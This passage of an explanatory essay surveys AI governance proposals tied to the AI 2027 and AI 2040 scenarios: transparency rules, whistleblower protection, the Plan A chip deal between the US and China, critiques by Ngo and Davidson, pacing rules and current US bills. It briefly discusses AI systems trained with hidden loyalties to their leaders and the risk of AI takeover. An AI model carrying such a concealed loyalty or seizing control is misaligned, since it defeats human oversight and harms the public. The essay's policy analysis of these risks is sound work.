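Companies could start by publishing their model specifications, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. If OpenBrain had published its vague Spec, readers could have asked who was in charge before the answer mattered. The AI Futures Project's 2025 post *Make The Prompt Public* discusses the standing instructions that companies give their chatbots. However, a specification only states what a company intends, and doesn't prove that the company trained the AI to follow it.

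Governments could require companies to disclose more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a requirement to publish information about AI systems as a first step toward transparency, with policymakers setting clear standards. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks companies to disclose how much of their own research they have automated, which would help outsiders judge how much of an advantage a short lead gives.

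The AI Futures Project's list of near-term policies also includes a limit on the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI they release. Even 1a3orn, who rejects much of Plan A, supports this. The limit wouldn't reveal how companies train their models, but it would stop a company from keeping a far stronger model to itself, as OpenBrain does from early 2027.

Rules like these work better if employees can report violations. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, would let staff at frontier companies report concerns about public safety or national security to the appropriate government offices without fear of retaliation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) applies the same idea to a government-led project, with protected channels for emergencies and a formal way to dissent. When the AI Futures Project discussed stronger whistleblower protections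 in the EU's code of practice for AI, a reader replied that the EU's whistleblowing directive was already quite extensive, although its implementation varied between countries.

But employees have to understand what is going on before they can report it, and by the time of the leak in AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff barely do. Whistleblower protection is therefore likely to be most useful early, while people still do enough of the research to recognise a hidden loyalty.

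## Can governments oversee AI companies without taking the power themselves?

Hardly anyone but a government can inspect an AI company, fine it, close its data centres or take it over. But officials with that much authority could also end up commanding the company's AI. In the estimate from Forethought's newsletter, company leaders acting alone accounted for only about a third of the risk, and most of the rest involved a head of government.

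In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo described the problem with requiring an AI company to open its records only to the government. Officials might catch a chief executive training AIs to serve the company. But a president could order that the same AIs stay loyal to him in a constitutional crisis, and the public would have no way of knowing.

### From a federal agency to Plan A

Larsen worked on government oversight before AI 2027. In 2023 he introduced the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for federal regulation of advanced AI. Its 2024 model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required developers of the riskiest systems to get a permit from a new federal agency. Such an agency can stop a reckless company, but the country relies on its ordinary institutions to keep the agency from abusing its power.

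Those institutions fail in AI 2027, where the Oversight Committee restrains OpenBrain but its members then control the AI themselves. AI 2040 contains a fuller design for avoiding this. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that Larsen started the project and had final say on its content, though the proposals belong to all six authors.

Plan A starts with computer chips, because training advanced AI takes huge numbers of them and only a few factories make them. In the scenario, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how it could work between governments that expect each other to cheat:

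1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and send inspectors to the factories.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records help trace the others. Alexander says the two governments could find about 98.5% of all chips.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing.

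New training runs stop during the first year, while people keep using existing models. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba then resume training, below a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. Other countries with AI programmes or chip factories join over a year or two, and the group becomes the Consortium.

Under the deal, each government regulates its own companies and can check that the others are doing the same. An American president who wanted AIs with a secret loyalty would have to hide that loyalty from Chinese auditors. The deal also creates no world regulator whose director could take command of everybody's AI.

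Kokotajlo said this wouldn't be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He considers openness and a wide spread of capable companies the most important steps, but he also described others. A limit on the growth of computing power and robots would slow the concentration of wealth, and the proceeds would go to citizens, most of whom would no longer have jobs. People could consult honest AI advisers, and governments could agree not to build extremely persuasive AIs.

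The scenario also includes reliable lie detectors, which voters use to check what politicians have done and plan to do. Kokotajlo admits that rulers could instead use them to purge potential whistleblowers.

### Who would decide?

In AI 2040, a training practice is banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a deal, because governments would learn a lot about each other's AI and then settle their disagreements by force.

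The AI Futures Project replied to another reader that a consortium of several governments is much less bad than one global dictator, especially if openness helps some of those governments remain democratic. One participant doubted that any democracy except the United States would have real influence, because China would refuse to be outvoted. Alexander's description of the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" gives this doubt some support.

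They would still have some power. According to Hamamoto, the scenario gives the United States 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%, with most of that 45% going to nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip factories. Plan A would therefore divide power among more governments than any single-project plan would, but it has no procedure to protect weak countries from strong ones.

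### What if there were only one project?

AI 2040 contrasts Plan A with a Plan B, in which the president merges the leading American labs into one project and ultimately controls it. The United States sabotages Chinese AI to stay ahead. Other countries ask how they can verify what the Americans are doing, but the US government won't let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The merger also removes the domestic rivals that might have exposed wrongdoing.

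An international project might be safer because no single president would own it. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work*, lists a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European countries run together, among the plans that might compete with Plan A. Under this plan, one international project would develop the most advanced AI, and regulation would keep all other projects substantially behind. However, this would leave the project's leaders without a close competitor.

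Any centralised project would need safeguards against the three conditions that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think make a coup easier. Developers would have to train the AIs to refuse illegal orders, even from the project's leaders, so that the AIs are not loyal only to those leaders. Outside experts would need enough access to the training process to look for hidden loyalties. Courts and legislators would need AI systems of similar ability to the project's best, so that its leaders do not have exclusive use of them. Staff would also need the protected reporting channels and formal right to dissent that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends.

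Kokotajlo suggested a law that would explicitly allow the US government to see what AI companies are doing and stop an intelligence explosion, while the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversaw the president's decisions. He said this needs more research. Such bodies might be too slow, as they are in AI 2027. If a committee met only every few months, it would struggle to oversee a project whose AI improved every week.

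### A regulator that resists capture

Larsen published his post on further work on 10 July 2026, a day after AI 2040. He wrote that he and his co-authors are "especially uncertain" about domestic governance in the United States, because the question is social and political and further outside their expertise. He asked other people to design a regulator that reasons well, has good internal incentives and won't be captured by the companies it regulates. Creating it would also have to be in the interest of existing power holders.

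AI 2040 includes a proposal for a regulator, but Larsen still considers the problem unsolved. He expects governments to face tens of trillions of dollars' worth of pressure from industry during an intelligence explosion. He also wants proposals for making government work better in general, since even a well-designed agency would still be part of a government under that pressure.

A month later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) offered four ways for the United States to slow its own AI companies. The group spent less than a week on the proposals and calls them tentative. They differ a lot in how much they leave to an official's judgement.

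| Rule | What companies would have to do | How people could abuse or evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their best models, including internal ones | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Use perhaps 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | Officials could take bribes to ignore violations, though auditors could catch this fairly easily |
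| Older AI for research | Automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | Companies and auditors could disagree about what counts as AI research |
| Maximum risk | Keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below a limit such as 1% a month | Officials could punish companies they dislike, and companies could put pressure on the assessors |

The AI Futures Project thinks the limit on risk is the best system if a government can run it well. Companies could move faster when they had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods. Several independent assessors would each have the same access as an employee and estimate the danger, and the regulator would combine their estimates. But nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased, which makes this option the most vulnerable to what the group calls "government malice".

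The minimum shares are a cruder rule because they slow research more at low levels of capability than at high levels, where extra time would be more valuable. However, every company faces the same percentages, and an auditor can check them without predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe. If the main fear is that officials will misuse their powers, this is a strong reason to prefer the cruder rule, even if it is somewhat less safe.

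A different advantage of the nine-month rule is that companies would probably release a model to the public before they could use it for their own AI research. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses its models for AI research first and releases them later.

Most of these rules depend on auditors, and someone has to choose them. The group suggests that the auditors could be government-certified private organisations, a public agency, or staff from rival companies, with help from whistleblowers and AI systems. A new agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress. Passing one would take time, but it would require legislators to agree to the agency's powers.

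### Ngo's objection to the optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who gave feedback on drafts of Plan A, later criticised it in his essay *Selective Optimism*. According to Zvi, Ngo regards the scenario as an optimistic forecast in which readers can't easily tell the authors' goals from details included for realism. Ngo would also prefer a slower transfer of control to AI, and doubts that a race with China will dominate AI politics as much as it does in the scenario.

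Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful assumptions from the realistic ones. He defended the emphasis on China by saying that people in Washington already think this way. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind repeated Ngo's complaint and added that so much detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project agreed that events would never unfold exactly as written but defended planning.

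These answers leave open whether the institutions would restrain a bad president, which is a particularly serious problem for the argument about power. Alexander says that in the scenario America "makes only good choices", while other countries follow their own interests. This is a reasonable way to show what a good policy could achieve, but a scenario with a wise president can't test those restraints. A test would require a version in which the president signs the deal and then tries to evade it at home.

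Kokotajlo accepted part of the criticism in July. He called the plan "too DC-brained" because it assumes the United States can't regulate AI until China agrees to do the same. Many Americans already want strong regulation whatever other countries do. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and seek a deal if China races ahead.

He suggested requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research and training, which he guessed would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo, testifying to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, spoke of cutting the share for AI research from around half to about 10%.

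The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if necessary, despite the usual objection that China would overtake it. But a domestic slowdown would provide at most a year of extra time, while an international deal could provide decades. With no foreign inspectors during that year, protection against a domestic seizure of power would also depend entirely on American institutions.

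### Davidson's "dry tinder"

Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, worries about what happens if the deal fails. Under Plan A, companies keep adding computing power but can't use most of it to speed up AI research. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, this computing power is the tinder. If the deal broke down, governments and companies could redirect it to AI research, and the race to superintelligence would go much faster than if there had been no deal.

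Unused algorithms would make this worse. Researchers would have to publish dangerous methods, and the Consortium would then forbid companies to use them. As *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out, a country that left the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips and knowledge to join the race. A government planning to break its promises could therefore gain a sudden lead, which is what Plan A should prevent.

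The AI Futures Project knew about this danger and proposes mutually assured compute destruction in response. Under this deal, the United States and China would build their new data centres where the other side could easily destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each government might also hold a switch that disables the other's machines. If the deal collapsed, both would lose the computing power they had added since signing it. The attacks would target hardware rather than people, so they should be less likely to start a war.

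The objection's importance depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson notes that if racing were already 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster race could add little risk. If the risk were 10%, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the added danger could be large. The AI Futures Project's view is closer to the pessimistic case. Eli Lifland, in an estimate Hamamoto quotes, gives humanity a 25% chance of avoiding an AI takeover if companies race.

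But the group has estimated a roughly 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040, so the destruction mechanism would have to work in a large share of the cases where governments try Plan A.

Larsen takes the objection seriously in his July post. He suggests a version of Plan A that limits computing power more and algorithms less, and says it would be easier to enforce. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold. But algorithms leak to secret projects and chips don't, which is why Plan A lets computing power grow. This version might therefore give more help to a government that cheats.

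### Does Plan A give governments too much control?

Zvi recommends reading Plan A and thinks it deserves serious work, but he explicitly does not endorse it. His main argument is that either governments will steer the development of AI, or private companies will, or nobody will, and he expects the last option to end with AIs in charge. He agrees that Plan A creates obvious dangers by expanding government power, but he doesn't think this makes it authoritarian, since much of it aims to prevent authoritarian rule.

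Many readers disagreed, and some compared chip tracking to a surveillance state. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that tracking is meant to let the United States and China know where the chips are, so that neither can secretly break the deal. A data centre the size of a small city is also much easier to watch than a person's laptop.

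This argument gets weaker as technology improves. Alexander himself expects that small computers could eventually train dangerous AI. Governments would then have to abandon the deal or inspect far more of what people do, so he wants the plan to achieve its purpose within a few decades. Zvi thinks the deeper disagreement is about whether superintelligence is coming. Someone who doesn't expect it has good reason to reject restrictions like these.

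### How likely is the plan?

In July, Kokotajlo remembered the odds for something like Plan A as 5% to 20%. Hamamoto, who consulted the written comparison of the plans, gives 3% to 15%. Either way, the authors think what they recommend will probably not happen. All five who gave figures consider a near-full-speed race the most likely course. Larsen, the most pessimistic of them, puts its probability at 50%.

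Success would not guarantee safety either. Kokotajlo cited a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even under Plan A and compared it to Russian roulette. He also pointed out that the plan aims to leave power less concentrated than the other plans would, but not necessarily less concentrated than it is today.

### What governments and companies do now

Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026) describes how the Trump administration mostly left AI companies alone until mid-2026. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement to give officials early access to the best models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the order rules out a licensing requirement, but that the government soon acted as if it had one. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic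 withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The advocacy group ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also treats these actions as a form of federal control. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Kokotajlo found the June restrictions encouraging because they showed how quickly a government can change its mind about AI. But if outsiders don't know the criteria, they can't tell whether officials have blocked a dangerous model or punished a company they dislike. Plan A's published training records would help outsiders judge whether the model was dangerous, but the regulator would have to publish its reasons to settle whether officials were punishing the company.

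Congress could write the government's powers into statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what else they would do:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not add binding federal safety standards.
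- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The last of these most resembles the AI Futures Project's proposals for embedded auditors and a slower pace, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will, so the check Kokotajlo suggested, by a court or a congressional committee, would matter a great deal under any of the three.

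Companies have internal checks as well. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) describes who controls Anthropic now that it sells shares to the public. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share. They lose that share's voting power once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The trustees can therefore restrain the founders through the board, but public shareholders can do almost nothing, even if they all agree.
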